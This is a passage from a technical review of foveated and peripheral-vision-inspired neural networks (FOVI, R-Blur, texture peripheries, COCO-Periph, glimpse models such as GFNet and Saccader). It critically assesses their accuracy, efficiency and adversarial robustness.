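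In a CNN with several layers that sample the centre more densely than the surround, receptive fields grow in proportion to eccentricity, and they grow faster in later layers. Brain scans show the same pattern in human V1 to V3. A version with almost uniform sampling lacks the growth with eccentricity, so that part of the match follows directly from the sampling rule.

### Accuracy at a matched budget

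Blauch and colleagues measured the benefit for classification by adapting DINOv3, a transformer trained on a very large image collection. They trained small corrections to its early layers. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the smaller of two versions. Each network with a small budget processes about a twelfth of the full image's pixels, and its three-fixation score comes from averaging its outputs over three fixation points.

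| Input | Pixels per fixation | One fixation | Three fixations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels wide | 50,176 | 79.4% | not run |
| FOVI | 3,976 | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| Uniform image, 64 pixels wide | 4,096 | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| FOVI with almost no foveation | 4,032 | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Log-polar image | 4,096 | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The comparison is well controlled. The uniform image controls for low resolution, the nearly unfoveated FOVI controls for the unusual convolution, and all of them average over the same number of fixations. Foveation itself adds 0.7 to 1 percentage point. The log-polar network did much worse, and Blauch and colleagues suspect that its rotated edges no longer suited DINOv3's existing filters.

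Three FOVI fixations take as much arithmetic as one pass over the full image and use about a quarter as many pixels, but score 5.9 points lower. The larger DINOv3 scored 87.1% on the full image and 84.4% with one FOVI fixation, which took a third of the arithmetic. Blauch and colleagues believe 84.4% is the best ImageNet result for any network limited to 4,096 pixels. But they didn't run the larger network on a small uniform image, so most of that score could come from the strength of DINOv3.

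Foveation helped more in a small CNN trained from scratch. The network could take 4,096 samples from images 256 pixels wide, and it averaged its outputs over up to 20 random fixations. Accuracy was higher with moderate foveation (a = 0.5) than with stronger foveation or almost uniform sampling.

Blauch and colleagues tried several explanations for the peak. The more uniform networks overfitted more, improving on their training pictures but not on new ones, perhaps because they learned irrelevant background. Training on crops a fifth the size of the picture helped the uniform networks over 20 fixations but not the foveated ones, so cropping can provide part of the same benefit. This suggests that foveation helps because ImageNet objects tend to sit near the centre at a convenient size. But allowing fixations further from the centre improved accuracy, which doesn't fit this explanation.

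Yu and colleagues (2025), studying cortical magnification, reached a similar view with networks that learn without labels. They trained the networks on head-camera video, including 559,522 frames of toddlers playing with 24 toys, cropped around the point where the child was looking. The networks learned to represent consecutive frames similarly. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on what the networks had learned, to test how well the representations separated objects.

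One study compared a blur that grew with eccentricity against a fisheye warp that magnified the centre. On CORe50, a set of videos of handheld objects, a ResNet-18 scored 60.8% with neither, 61.3% with the blur, 63.4% with the warp and 64.1% with both. On the toddler videos, the warp raised the score by only 0.6 points and the blur lowered it by 1.1, both less than the variation between training runs. The blur may have lowered the score because the toys filled so much of the frame that it covered part of them.

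Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with the same toys on black, which left no background to suppress. The warp still helped a little (95.5% against 94.6%), so they attribute part of its benefit to making objects larger. Cropping also makes objects larger, but the warp beat plain cropping at every crop size except the tightest. The statistical support is weak, with three runs per condition, and the effect is a few percentage points at most.

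Neither paper tested corrupted or attacked images. For that the evidence comes from other designs.

### Cropping away an attack

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) is the earliest of them. It uses "foveation" to mean cropping, so the network processes only one region of the image, enlarged to the usual input size. The experiments tested three CNNs on ImageNet and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

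For each image, Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network fail. These perturbations lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping the perturbed images to a hand-drawn box around the object restored it to 78.0%. The other two networks, GoogLeNet and VGG, recovered to within 3 to 4 points of their clean accuracy. Crops chosen by a model that predicts eye-catching locations worked nearly as well.

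The proposed explanation assumes that a small change affects a network's score almost linearly. If T is the crop, x the image, e the perturbation and w the network's effective weights, the score after cropping is roughly w·T(x) + w·T(e). The network has learned to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so the crop hardly affects the first term. It has not learned to respond in the same way to a shifted and resized perturbation, so the second term shrinks.

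Two controls support this. Cropping also removes clutter, so Luo and colleagues computed attacks on images already cropped to the object, then shifted the crop to include a little background. AlexNet's accuracy still rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, so removing clutter can't be the main cause. Using ten crops instead of one added comparatively little, which rules out averaging as the explanation.

The same experiment also showed a weakness in the defence. An attack computed on the crop lowered accuracy to between 2% and 3%, just as it does for a whole image, and accuracy recovered only after switching to a crop that the attack had not included. Luo and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a system can always change its crop. But an attacker can average the gradient over many possible crops, a method that Athalye and colleagues later applied to random defences. The smallest successful perturbation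 is also easy to undo, because it only just pushes the image over the boundary between two labels. When the perturbation size was fixed at a barely visible level for all images, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points, well short of full recovery.

### R-Blur and its attacks

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) tests blur that grows with eccentricity under much stronger attacks. It puts a fixed transform called R-Blur in front of a widened ResNet-18. R-Blur adds random noise to the image, then makes one copy in colour and one in grey. It blurs each copy according to distance from the fixation point and mixes the two, so that the surround is both blurry and grey. On a 224-pixel image, the strongest blur has a standard deviation of about 11 pixels.

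Shah and Raj chose fixation points at random during training. For testing, they used DeepGaze-III, a network that predicts where people look. It starts with the picture as R-Blur renders it when fixed on the top left corner, produces a map of likely gaze positions, and picks a point from the map. It then masks that area and repeats the process until it has five points. The final answer is the average of the classifier's outputs over all five.

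The attack was 25 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The table shows ImageNet results, with the attack column averaged over several strengths up to about 2/255 per pixel.

| Network | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 0.1% | 33.6% | 70.3% |
| Average over five tilted or shifted copies | 2.0% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
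| Retinal resampling | 2.2% | 32.5% | 67.7% |
| VOneNet's V1 block | 11.9% | 35.8% | 68.7% |
| R-Blur | 17.2% | 39.0% | 60.5% |
| Adversarial training | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.3% |

R-Blur was the most robust of the biological designs, but it lost 10 points on clean images. Adversarial training did slightly better on clean images and far better under attack. R-Blur's only advantage over it was 5 points on corrupted images. The second row controls for averaging over several views, which by itself gives almost no protection.

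Manish Reddy Vuyyuru, Andrzej Banburski and colleagues proposed the retinal resampling in 2020, along with a second mechanism, "cortical fixations", which processes regions of the image at several scales. They reported that both protected networks against small perturbations. Shah and Raj re-ran the resampling with DeepGaze fixations and found little protection on ImageNet. They didn't report a separate test of the cortical fixations, so the evidence for that mechanism rests on the original experiments.

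Randomness could have masked the gradients here, as it could with VOneNet. Shah and Raj took sound precautions against this. They drew the noise once and reused it for every test image, so the attack faced a network with no randomness left. Averaging ten gradients at each step then made no difference, and neither did raising the number of steps much beyond 25. They also chose the five fixation points on the unattacked image and kept them fixed. In actual use, the gaze model would process the attacked image, and an attacker could try to steer the fixations towards useless parts of the picture, which the experiments don't cover.

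Shah and Raj also tested robustness in a way that doesn't depend on any particular attack. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify a size of change within which the answer is very unlikely to alter. On 200 images each from ImageNet and Ecoset, a dataset of everyday object categories, an R-Blur network trained without noise kept more than half the certified accuracy of one trained with noise. So the blur and the loss of colour provide some robustness beyond what comes from training with noise.

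### Which part of R-Blur helps

Shah and Raj removed one component at a time on a ten-category subset of Ecoset, where the full design kept about 45% accuracy at a limit of 0.008. Training noise contributed most, followed by the graded blur and then by using five fixations instead of a single central one. The loss of colour mattered only slightly. Noise also contributed most in the VOneNet results.

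They also replaced the graded blur with a uniform one, which barely improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy. They take this as evidence for foveation. The control is unfair, however, because the uniform blur left the network little detail to classify from. Its standard deviation was 10.5 pixels, almost the maximum that R-Blur applies anywhere. By the formula in the previous section, such a blur keeps 42% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 50 pixels and 3% in one that repeats every 25.

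Shah and Raj did not test a mild uniform blur, which would be a better control. This omission matters more because they found that raising the constant that scales the blur above 0.01 had no significant effect on accuracy or robustness. At 0.01, the strongest blur on a 224-pixel image is about 2.2 pixels, close to the 1.5-pixel uniform blur that Li and colleagues put in front of a ResNet-18. A uniform 2-pixel blur, with the same noise and the same five views, could quite possibly match R-Blur.

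Shah and Raj argue that better fixations would recover the lost clean accuracy. They tried 49 fixation points per image and counted an image as correct if any of them gave the right label. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 10 points, to about the level of the plain ResNet. But this scoring uses the right answer to choose among 49 attempts, which would raise almost any classifier's accuracy. The result is an upper limit on what a gaze model could achieve and gives little evidence of how close a real one could get.

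### Foveated tokens in a transformer

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea inside the network. In each layer, every token gathers information from its surroundings at three scales. A small classifier then selects or rejects each token. Only the selected tokens take part in attention, and the rest pass to the next layer unchanged. A training penalty keeps the share of selected tokens near a set budget.

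Akkaya and colleagues' experiments test selective processing, and they acknowledge that the resemblance to the eye is loose. All positions get the same three scales, so nothing becomes coarser with distance from a fixation point, and the network can choose many separate regions at once.

They trained on 100 ImageNet categories and compared their network with DeiT-S, a standard transformer of the same size. The attack column averages the results of 12 attacks and one random-noise test.

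| Network | Tokens processed | Attacks and noise | Corruptions | Clean images | Arithmetic (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 100% | 26.3% | 56.0% | 80.9% | 4.60 |
| Foveated, full budget | 100% | 32.5% | 62.9% | 84.5% | 4.63 |
| Foveated, 50% budget | 56% | 33.3% | 57.8% | 81.9% | 3.01 |
| Foveated, 20% budget | 29% | 45.9% | 48.2% | 75.4% | 2.09 |

Akkaya and colleagues report a headline gain of 27% in adversarial robustness. This is a relative gain, with accuracy rising 7 points from 26.3% to 33.3%. Without the noise test, it rises from 22.3% to 29.7%. The version that processes every token achieves nearly all of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from gathering information at three scales. Dropping half of the tokens then adds 0.8 points under attack and cuts the arithmetic by a third, but loses 5.1 points on corrupted images and 2.6 on clean ones.

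The 20% budget looks much more robust, but results from the individual attacks cast doubt on this. At a limit of 8/255, this network kept 46.7% accuracy under Auto-PGD but only 16.6% under a simpler ten-step attack with momentum. When a strong attack does so much worse than a simple one, the cause is probably a problem with the gradients. Akkaya and colleagues attacked the network with its hard yes-or-no choices in place, and these have no useful gradient. The attack could therefore change the content of the tokens, but no gradient showed how to change which ones the network picked. For training they had used a smooth substitute for those choices, and attacking through it would be the obvious next test. Under the momentum attack, the 50% version kept 3.1% and DeiT-S 0.9%, so neither withstands a change of that size.

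### Foveating to save computation

Much recent interest in foveation concerns reducing computation rather than improving robustness. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many tokens and 16 times as much attention arithmetic. Blauch and colleagues calculate that 20 foveated fixations at 64 by 64 samples need about a hundredth of the arithmetic of one pass over an image 1,024 pixels wide. Below a width of about 400 pixels, the rest of the network needs more arithmetic than attention does, so the reduction on ordinary ImageNet pictures is modest.

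Robots benefit from a sharp centre and a coarse surround because they need a wide view and fine detail at the point where they are working. Blauch and colleagues cite two robot systems from 2025, *Eye, Robot* and *Look, Focus, Act*, that use more processing for the centre of gaze than for the surround, with better reported results on robot tasks. Both use a few fixed resolutions instead of a smooth decline. *Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of patches for very large images. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, need such images to read small print. Simulators for training robots could also need less computation, because they would trace fewer rays of light for a foveated camera.

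For these purposes, a designer can choose the strength of foveation based only on compute and accuracy, and has no reason to match human acuity or errors. FOVI worked best with DINOv3 at a = 2.79, which is much weaker foveation than the a = 0.5 it uses to model receptive fields in the brain.

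## What happens when a network sees its periphery as texture?

The foveated networks described so far treat peripheral vision as a loss of resolution. Human peripheral vision also jumbles the details it picks up. *SideEye* (Fridman, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) simulates what a person can see around any chosen point of gaze. In one of its street scenes, a pedestrian disappears when the driver looks at the centre of the dashboard. A few experiments have given networks this texture-like periphery or compared networks with it.

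### Crowding and the pooling theory

*Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System* (Brown, DuTell and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the difference between crowding and blur. A person looks at a cross with a lone G on its left and a G between a K and a P on its right. The lone G is easy to read and the flanked one is hard, although both are the same size and equally far from the cross. When Brown and colleagues blurred the picture until the flanked G was unreadable, the lone G was unreadable too, so poor resolution would affect both letters, while crowding affects only the flanked one.

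Moving the K and the P away makes the G readable again. The distance required is about half the eccentricity, a rule of thumb called Bouma's law. When the letters are closer than that, people in these experiments can often make out strokes and corners but can't tell where they belong. The neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin wrote in 1976 that a word in the periphery "only seems to have a 'statistical' existence".

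In 2009 Benjamin Balas, Lisa Nakano and Ruth Rosenholtz proposed an explanation. On their account, the visual system covers the periphery with overlapping pooling regions and keeps only summary statistics for each one, such as its average brightness and how often edges of different orientations occur together. Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli built a model of this kind for the whole visual field in 2011 and linked it to area V2. The width of a region grows in proportion to its distance from the point of gaze:

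region width = s × eccentricity

The constant s is the scaling. If s is 0.5, a region centred 10 degrees from the point of gaze is 5 degrees wide. In a row of letters spaced 1 degree apart, about five fall into that region, and their strokes all go into one set of statistics. At 2 degrees from the point of gaze, the region is 1 degree wide and holds one letter, so its statistics describe only that letter.

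The theory applies to more than rows of letters. According to Brown and colleagues, models that use these statistics predict which objects people will fail to recognise in clutter and which visual searches will be slow. The statistics also keep enough information to predict what people can do at a glance, such as name the type of scene or notice a stop sign.

### From statistics to metamers and texforms

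Most of these models use the statistics that Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published in 2000 to describe textures. Their method passes an image through oriented filters at several scales, much like the Gabor filters of a V1 model, and records 700 to 1,000 numbers. Some measure the spread of brightness and colour. Others measure how strongly the outputs of two filters, or of one filter at two nearby positions, rise and fall together. These correlations reflect long contours, repeating patterns, corners and the sharpness of edges.

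A row of eight pixels, each +1 for light or −1 for dark, roughly shows what a correlation keeps. In a striped row (+1, −1, +1, −1 and so on), each of the seven pairs of neighbours has a product of −1, so the average is −1. Shifting the stripes by one pixel doesn't change the average. A row with four light pixels followed by four dark ones has six pairs with a product of +1 and one with −1, so the average is 0.71. All three rows have the same overall brightness. The average distinguishes the stripes from the single edge, but it is the same wherever the stripes start and whichever side of the edge is light.

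To find out what a set of statistics leaves out, researchers start with random noise and keep adjusting its pixels until its statistics match those of a photograph. Portilla and Simoncelli matched the statistics over the whole image. Freeman and Simoncelli matched them within many overlapping regions, which kept the fovea almost intact and scrambled the surroundings more and more towards the edge. If the model discards only what human vision discards, a person looking at the centre should be unable to tell the result from the original, or from a second version made from different noise. Different images that look the same in this way are called metamers.

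Texforms come from the same procedure, with the simulated point of gaze placed outside the picture so that the whole object falls in the periphery. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) describes them as images that keep an object's coarse layout and local texture. A texform of a cat looks scrambled to someone looking straight at it, so texforms aren't metamers in ordinary viewing. Researchers use them to study the middle stages of vision, which respond to texture and rough form.

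### How wide are the pooling regions?

Freeman and Simoncelli found a critical scaling of 0.46, the largest value at which people could not tell their images apart. Receptive fields in V2 grow with eccentricity at a similar rate, so the model seemed to measure a property of V2. "Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers" (Wallis et al., 2019) disputed this.

Freeman and Simoncelli compared synthetic images with each other, using four pictures. Wallis and colleagues used 400 pictures and also compared synthetic images with the originals. Comparison with the original is the stricter test, because two scrambled images can resemble each other without resembling the photograph. *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (Deza and Konkle, 2020) lists the values that each group found. For two synthetic images, Wallis and colleagues obtained about 0.4, not far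 from the earlier result. Against the original, they obtained about 0.2 and 0.35, apparently for scenes and textures respectively. Arturo Deza and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with ten pictures, with 0.5 between synthetic images and 0.24 against the original.

These results don't rule out pooling, because regions of one fixed size can produce different critical scalings for different pictures. Moving pebbles around within a patch of gravel hardly changes its appearance, so large regions are good enough there, but the same shuffling breaks the straight edge of a building. On this view, the true regions must be no wider than the most demanding picture allows. That lowers the scaling to about 0.2, which no longer matches V2. In the earlier example, a region at 10 degrees would then be 2 degrees wide and hold two letters instead of five, which makes it harder to explain why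 crowding reaches as far as it does.

Rosenholtz's group relies on a different kind of evidence. Its version of the theory, the texture tiling model, also uses the Portilla-Simoncelli statistics. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2024), in *COCO-Periph*, defend the model because researchers have tested it on an unusually wide range of tasks, including search, object recognition and several kinds of scene perception. In these tests, people look directly at the transformed images, and their accuracy predicts how well other people do the same task on the originals in the periphery. A model can predict accuracy in this way without producing perfect metamers. The evidence is therefore good that the periphery keeps something like texture statistics, but weaker on exactly which statistics it keeps and over how large an area it computes them.

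### Training networks on a texture periphery

Older methods can take hours to make one of these images, which is too slow for training a network on tens of thousands. Deza and Konkle used a method that takes about a second. One network converts the photograph into features, the method blends the features in each peripheral region with noise that has the same texture statistics, and a second network converts the result back into pixels. Deza and Konkle set the scaling at 0.4, which made the distortion strong enough for people to notice.

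They trained networks to sort photographs into 20 types of scene, such as kitchens, bridges and waterfalls, with 4,500 training pictures of each. Some networks received pictures with a texture periphery. Others received pictures with either a blur that grew with eccentricity or a uniform blur. A reference group received pictures that had passed through the same two conversion networks without any added texture. They trained ten networks for each type of input with each of two back-ends, AlexNet and ResNet-18, making 80 networks in all.

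The comparison depends on whether the texture and the blurs remove equal amounts of information. Deza and Konkle adjusted both blurs until the blurred images matched the texture images on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the reference picture. The match does not hold on other measures of distance from the reference.

| Measure | Texture periphery | Graded blur | Uniform blur |
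|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity (1 = identical) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Squared pixel error (0 = identical) | 977 | 507 | 459 |
| Distance in a trained CNN's features (0 = identical) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Pixel by pixel, the texture images are about twice as distorted as the blurred ones, and Deza and Konkle argue that this puts the texture networks at a disadvantage. But in the features of a trained CNN, the texture images are much closer to the reference than the blurred ones are. The texture method works on the features of a CNN from the same family, so it probably preserves what another CNN needs for classification. The advantage over blur may therefore come more from the similarity between the networks than from peripheral vision.

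The texture networks classified scenes about as well as the reference networks and better than either blurred group. When Deza and Konkle covered part of the picture from one side, from the top, in the centre or around the edge, the texture networks were still nearly as accurate as the reference networks, while the blurred groups did far worse. Deza and Konkle call this robustness to occlusion, but the texture networks were robust only in comparison with the blurred groups and did no better than networks with an ordinary periphery.

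A third experiment placed one scene in the centre of a picture and a different one around it. Like people, networks with either kind of foveated input favoured the central scene, and they did so more strongly than the reference and uniform-blur networks. Deza and Konkle had expected the reverse, since the networks had to learn from a damaged periphery. A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so the preference must have developed in training. It might help a network ignore misleading backgrounds, but the study did not test that. The network could still use a shortcut in the centre of the picture just as easily as before.

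The texture networks relied on fine detail as much as the reference networks, or slightly more, while both blurred groups relied on coarse detail. Ordinary networks are most vulnerable to fine patterns, so there is some reason to doubt that a texture periphery would make a network hard to attack. Deza and Konkle did not attack their networks and describe the effect on adversarial robustness as an open question. Testing it would need the precautions discussed for VOneNet, since noise in the texture stage could mask the gradients.

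Scene classification also suits a texture representation. A forest or an ocean is recognisable from its texture alone, and Deza and Konkle cite evidence that people use texture to classify scenes. Recognising an object depends more on how its parts are arranged, which a texture periphery scrambles.

### Do robust networks resemble the periphery?

Harrington and Deza started from robustness instead, and asked whether adversarially trained networks represent images as the human periphery does. If they do, a texture-like periphery might be one reason why small perturbations don't fool people.

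They took two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and inverted them. Starting from noise, they adjusted the pixels of a new image x′ to minimise

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where x is the original photograph and g gives the responses of the network's second-to-last layer. The new image is then nearly the same as the original as far as that layer is concerned. They did this for about 100 photographs in each of nine animal classes, with two different starting noises, and also made texforms of the same photographs. Images from the adversarially trained network look like distorted versions of the original. Images from the ordinary network bear no resemblance to it, although the network responds to them in the same way.

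Twelve students, none familiar with adversarial images, spent about six hours each on two tasks while keeping their eyes on a central point. In one, they saw three images one after another, for 100 milliseconds each and at the same distance from that point, and picked the odd one out, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. In the other, they saw an image at the centre of gaze and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it, where guessing gives 50%.

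People distinguished the ordinary network's images from the originals almost perfectly at every eccentricity. For the adversarially trained network's images, accuracy fell with eccentricity and was close to chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Accuracy for texforms fell along almost the same curve. The pattern held in both tasks and for individual participants. In a separate check, the adversarially trained network classified texforms correctly nearly twice as often as the ordinary network.

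Harrington and Deza conclude that adversarial training leads a network to something close to the transformation in peripheral vision, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The images from the ordinary network look like noise, which people can tell from a dog at any distance from fixation, so the contrast with them reveals little about the periphery. The match between the other two curves is partly built in, because Harrington and Deza chose the texform settings to make the distortion as similar as possible to that of the robust images. Any distortion that keeps the coarse layout and disturbs the detail should become harder to notice further from fixation. The study didn't include images with ordinary blur or random pixel shifts at the same level of distortion, which would show whether the agreement is special to texture.

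Harrington and Deza also suggest a mechanism. As people look around, the same object lands sometimes in the fovea and sometimes in the periphery, so they learn it from many distorted versions. That might work like data augmentation and make small changes to the image less important. Testing this would require training a network on texforms and then attacking it, which Harrington and Deza had not done because making hundreds of thousands of texforms could take months.

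### People against object detectors

For COCO-Periph, Harrington and colleagues used more than six months of computing time to run the texture tiling model on COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects. They simplified the model by making the pooling regions the same size across each picture, as if the whole picture lay 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the point of gaze. No eye receives such an image, but it lets researchers test a whole picture at a single eccentricity.

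They first ran standard object detectors on these images. A detector draws a box around each object and names it. Average precision scores both the boxes and the names, out of 100.

| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with a large FocalNet | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO-Periph | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

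Faster R-CNN, which uses a ResNet-50 as its back-end, and DINO, the strongest detector in the test, both lost most of their precision between 10 and 20 degrees. Training on the transformed images tripled Faster R-CNN's score at 20 degrees but lowered its score on ordinary pictures by 2.9 points.

Part of the decline is an artefact, because the texture model can move an object out of the box that people drew for it. Harrington and colleagues allowed for this when they compared detectors with people. They chose 26 photographs, digitally removed one object from a copy of each, and showed ten volunteers both versions in random order. The volunteers kept their eyes on a point 5 to 20 degrees from the object, as an eye tracker confirmed, and said which version contained it. For the detectors, the researchers enlarged the target box and counted any detection inside it, even one with the wrong label.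 A detector was correct on a trial if its total score in the enlarged box was higher with the object present than without it.

Even on these terms, people did better than every detector trained only on ordinary pictures. Harrington and colleagues measured the eccentricity at which accuracy fell to 75%, halfway between chance and perfect, and it was more than 5 degrees farther out for people than for these detectors. The detectors' accuracy also dropped abruptly, while people's declined gradually. As a control, five people did the same task on the transformed images, and their accuracy stayed close to that of people who viewed the originals in the periphery. The texture model had therefore kept the information people needed for the task, but the detectors could not use it.

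Training on COCO-Periph moved the detector's 75% point outwards by nearly 5 degrees, narrowing but not closing the gap. The gain came from finding objects better, since the trained detector was worse than the original at naming an object when given its location. *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery*, an abstract, suggests that matching people may require changes to later stages of the network as well as to its input.

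Training on COCO-Periph hardly changed robustness. On COCO images with 15 kinds of corruption, the original Faster R-CNN scored 17.3, a version trained first on ordinary images and then on COCO-Periph scored 17.5, and a version trained on COCO-Periph from the start scored 16.7. Harrington and colleagues write that this last version was slightly better than the original on average, but the scores they report show it was slightly worse. Both versions trained on COCO-Periph improved on corruptions that bend or displace parts of the image, with the score on an elastic distortion, for example, rising from 11.9 to about 15. Both got worse on noise and contrast changes. The texture model itself displaces parts of the image, so this looks like ordinary data augmentation, in which a network becomes robust to whatever resembles its training images.

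### Do networks crowd as people do?

In the COCO-Periph experiment, people found the target at greater eccentricities when it was large and when the picture contained few objects. Neither factor made much difference to the detectors, including those trained on the peripheral images. A texture-like input therefore isn't enough to make a network show crowding, even though its statistics are supposed to capture it. The test used only 26 pictures and measured clutter crudely, by counting marked objects, so it could have missed a weak effect.

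Human vision also shows uncrowding, in which adding more clutter makes a task easier. People judge whether the lower of two short vertical lines lies slightly to the left or right of the upper one. Putting a square around the lines makes this harder, but adding a row of squares on both sides makes it easier again. Apparently the squares group together, separately from the lines. The simplest pooling models are hard to reconcile with this, because in them extra clutter inside a region can only add confusion. Adrien Doerig and colleagues also argued that a feedforward network, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, cannot produce the effect.

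Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested this claim on VGG19, a feedforward CNN with small filters. They trained it on pictures with the lines and squares side by side, then tested it with the lines inside the squares. In one version, they kept the ImageNet weights fixed and trained only a final classifier. This network judged isolated lines better than chance but fell to chance when any number of squares surrounded them. In the other version, they fine-tuned the network, so training on the new task also adjusted the earlier layers. Accuracy was then high for isolated lines, lower with one square, and rose steadily as they added more squares.

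That result comes from the best run. Doshi and colleagues trained eight copies. One failed to learn, and only about two of the other seven showed clear uncrowding. AlexNet never learned to judge surrounded lines, even when trained directly on them, perhaps because its large first-layer filters and wide stride miss such a small offset. The experiment shows that feedforward networks can uncrowd, but it gives no reason to expect that they normally will.

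Their main experiment, on tracing a curve through clutter, had a similar outcome. Each picture contained 256 small striped patches, and in half of the pictures 12 of them lined up along a hidden curve. A simple classifier using the features AlexNet learned from ImageNet correctly judged whether a curve was present at most 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 94%. A vision transformer without fine-tuning reached only 58%, despite its attention between image patches. Networks trained to classify photographs evidently have the capacity to group elements as people do, but that training doesn't lead them to use this capacity.

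### Texture in networks and in human perception

Ordinary CNNs rely heavily on texture, which might suggest that they at least represent texture as people do. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, checked this with 12 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, several ResNets and VGG19. They described each image by how strongly every pair of feature maps in a layer responds at the same places:

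G(i, j) = Σ F(i, m) × F(j, m)

Here F(i, m) is the response of feature i at position m, and the sum runs over all positions. The table of G values discards the positions of features, much as the Portilla-Simoncelli statistics do. Programs that generate artificial textures often use this table.

The test images were 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". De Paolis and colleagues grouped the images into 47 clusters using only the G values, then measured how much information an image's cluster gives about its human category. A perfect match would give about 5.5 bits. The best layer of the best network gave 2.7, roughly half. Later layers generally did better than earlier ones.

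They then compared each network's best result with its Brain-Score, which covers behaviour as well as brain recordings. The correlations were slightly negative for every part of the score, from −0.03 to −0.26, and none was statistically significant. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the study makes a strong link unlikely but can't exclude a moderate one. Another limitation is that the human categories are words, and two fabrics that look alike may have different names. Still, a designer who wants a network with a human-like texture periphery can't assume that a high Brain-Score indicates one, and would have to measure the network's texture perception separately.

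## Does looking in successive glimpses help?

Foveated networks such as FOVI and R-Blur can process an image from several fixation points, but they average the predictions, and what the classifier computes at one point doesn't affect the choice of the next. A glimpse model processes a small part of the image, combines the result with stored information from earlier glimpses, and uses the combination to choose the next location.

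### One run through the loop

In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) divide every model of this kind into five parts. A sampling stage turns a location into a glimpse, a backbone network extracts features from the glimpse, and a memory combines them with those from earlier glimpses. A policy then picks the next location, and a task head turns the memory's contents into an answer.

GFNet, the Glance and Focus Network from 2020, also has a rule for stopping. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) describe it in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*. GFNet first shrinks a 224-pixel image to 96 by 96 pixels and classifies it. If the probability of the top label is above a set threshold, it stops. Otherwise its policy picks a point, and GFNet crops a 96 by 96 patch around that point from the full-resolution image. It updates its answer, checks the threshold again,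 and continues for up to four glimpses. The first glimpse covers the whole image coarsely, like peripheral vision, and each later one covers 18% of the image in full detail.

Four glimpses of 96 by 96 pixels total 36,864 pixels, 27% fewer than the 50,176 in the full image. Stopping early saves more. If half of the images needed one glimpse and the other half needed all four, the network would process an average of 23,040 pixels, or 46% of the full image. But the saving depends on the glimpses being small. GFNet also comes in a version with 128-pixel glimpses, and four of those total 65,536 pixels, more than the full image. The policy and the memory also add some computation.

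With 96-pixel glimpses, GFNet scored 75.9% on clean ImageNet pictures, slightly below the 76.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50. But it needs two ResNet-50 backbones, one for the first glance and one for the patches.

### Why the choice of location is hard to train

Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would alter the error. This doesn't work for the weights that determine which location the network chooses to look at, a choice researchers call hard attention. Suppose the policy gives three locations probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the network crops the second one. A small change to a weight might turn 30% into 30.1%, but the crop stays the same, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. The soft attention in a transformer gives a useful gradient, but the network has to process every patch.

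The usual way around the problem is reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward for each attempt. The standard rule, REINFORCE, changes the policy's score for each location like this:

change in score = step size × (r − b) × (c − p)

Here r is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the average reward, c is 1 for the chosen location and 0 for the others, and p is the location's probability. In the example, suppose b is 0.6. If the answer was right, the second location's score rises by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 steps, while the other two scores fall by 0.20 and 0.08. If the answer was wrong, the second location's score falls by 0.42 steps.

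Training this way works in principle but is slow, because the model gets only one reward for the whole sequence of choices. A right answer therefore also rewards any useless glimpses. With 1,000 categories, an untrained classifier is nearly always wrong, so at first the reward carries almost no information.

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, overcame this problem with pretraining. Their model takes six glimpses from 361 possible locations, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ different sequences, far too many to explore by trial and error. They first trained the classifier on patches from all 361 locations. They then ranked each image's locations by the classifier's highest score for any label there, and trained the policy to produce the locations in that order. After that, they switched to REINFORCE. With a stronger classifier and larger images, the model reached 75.0% on ImageNet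 from six patches that covered 29% of the image. It still needs a lot of computation, because the part that selects the patches processes the whole image.

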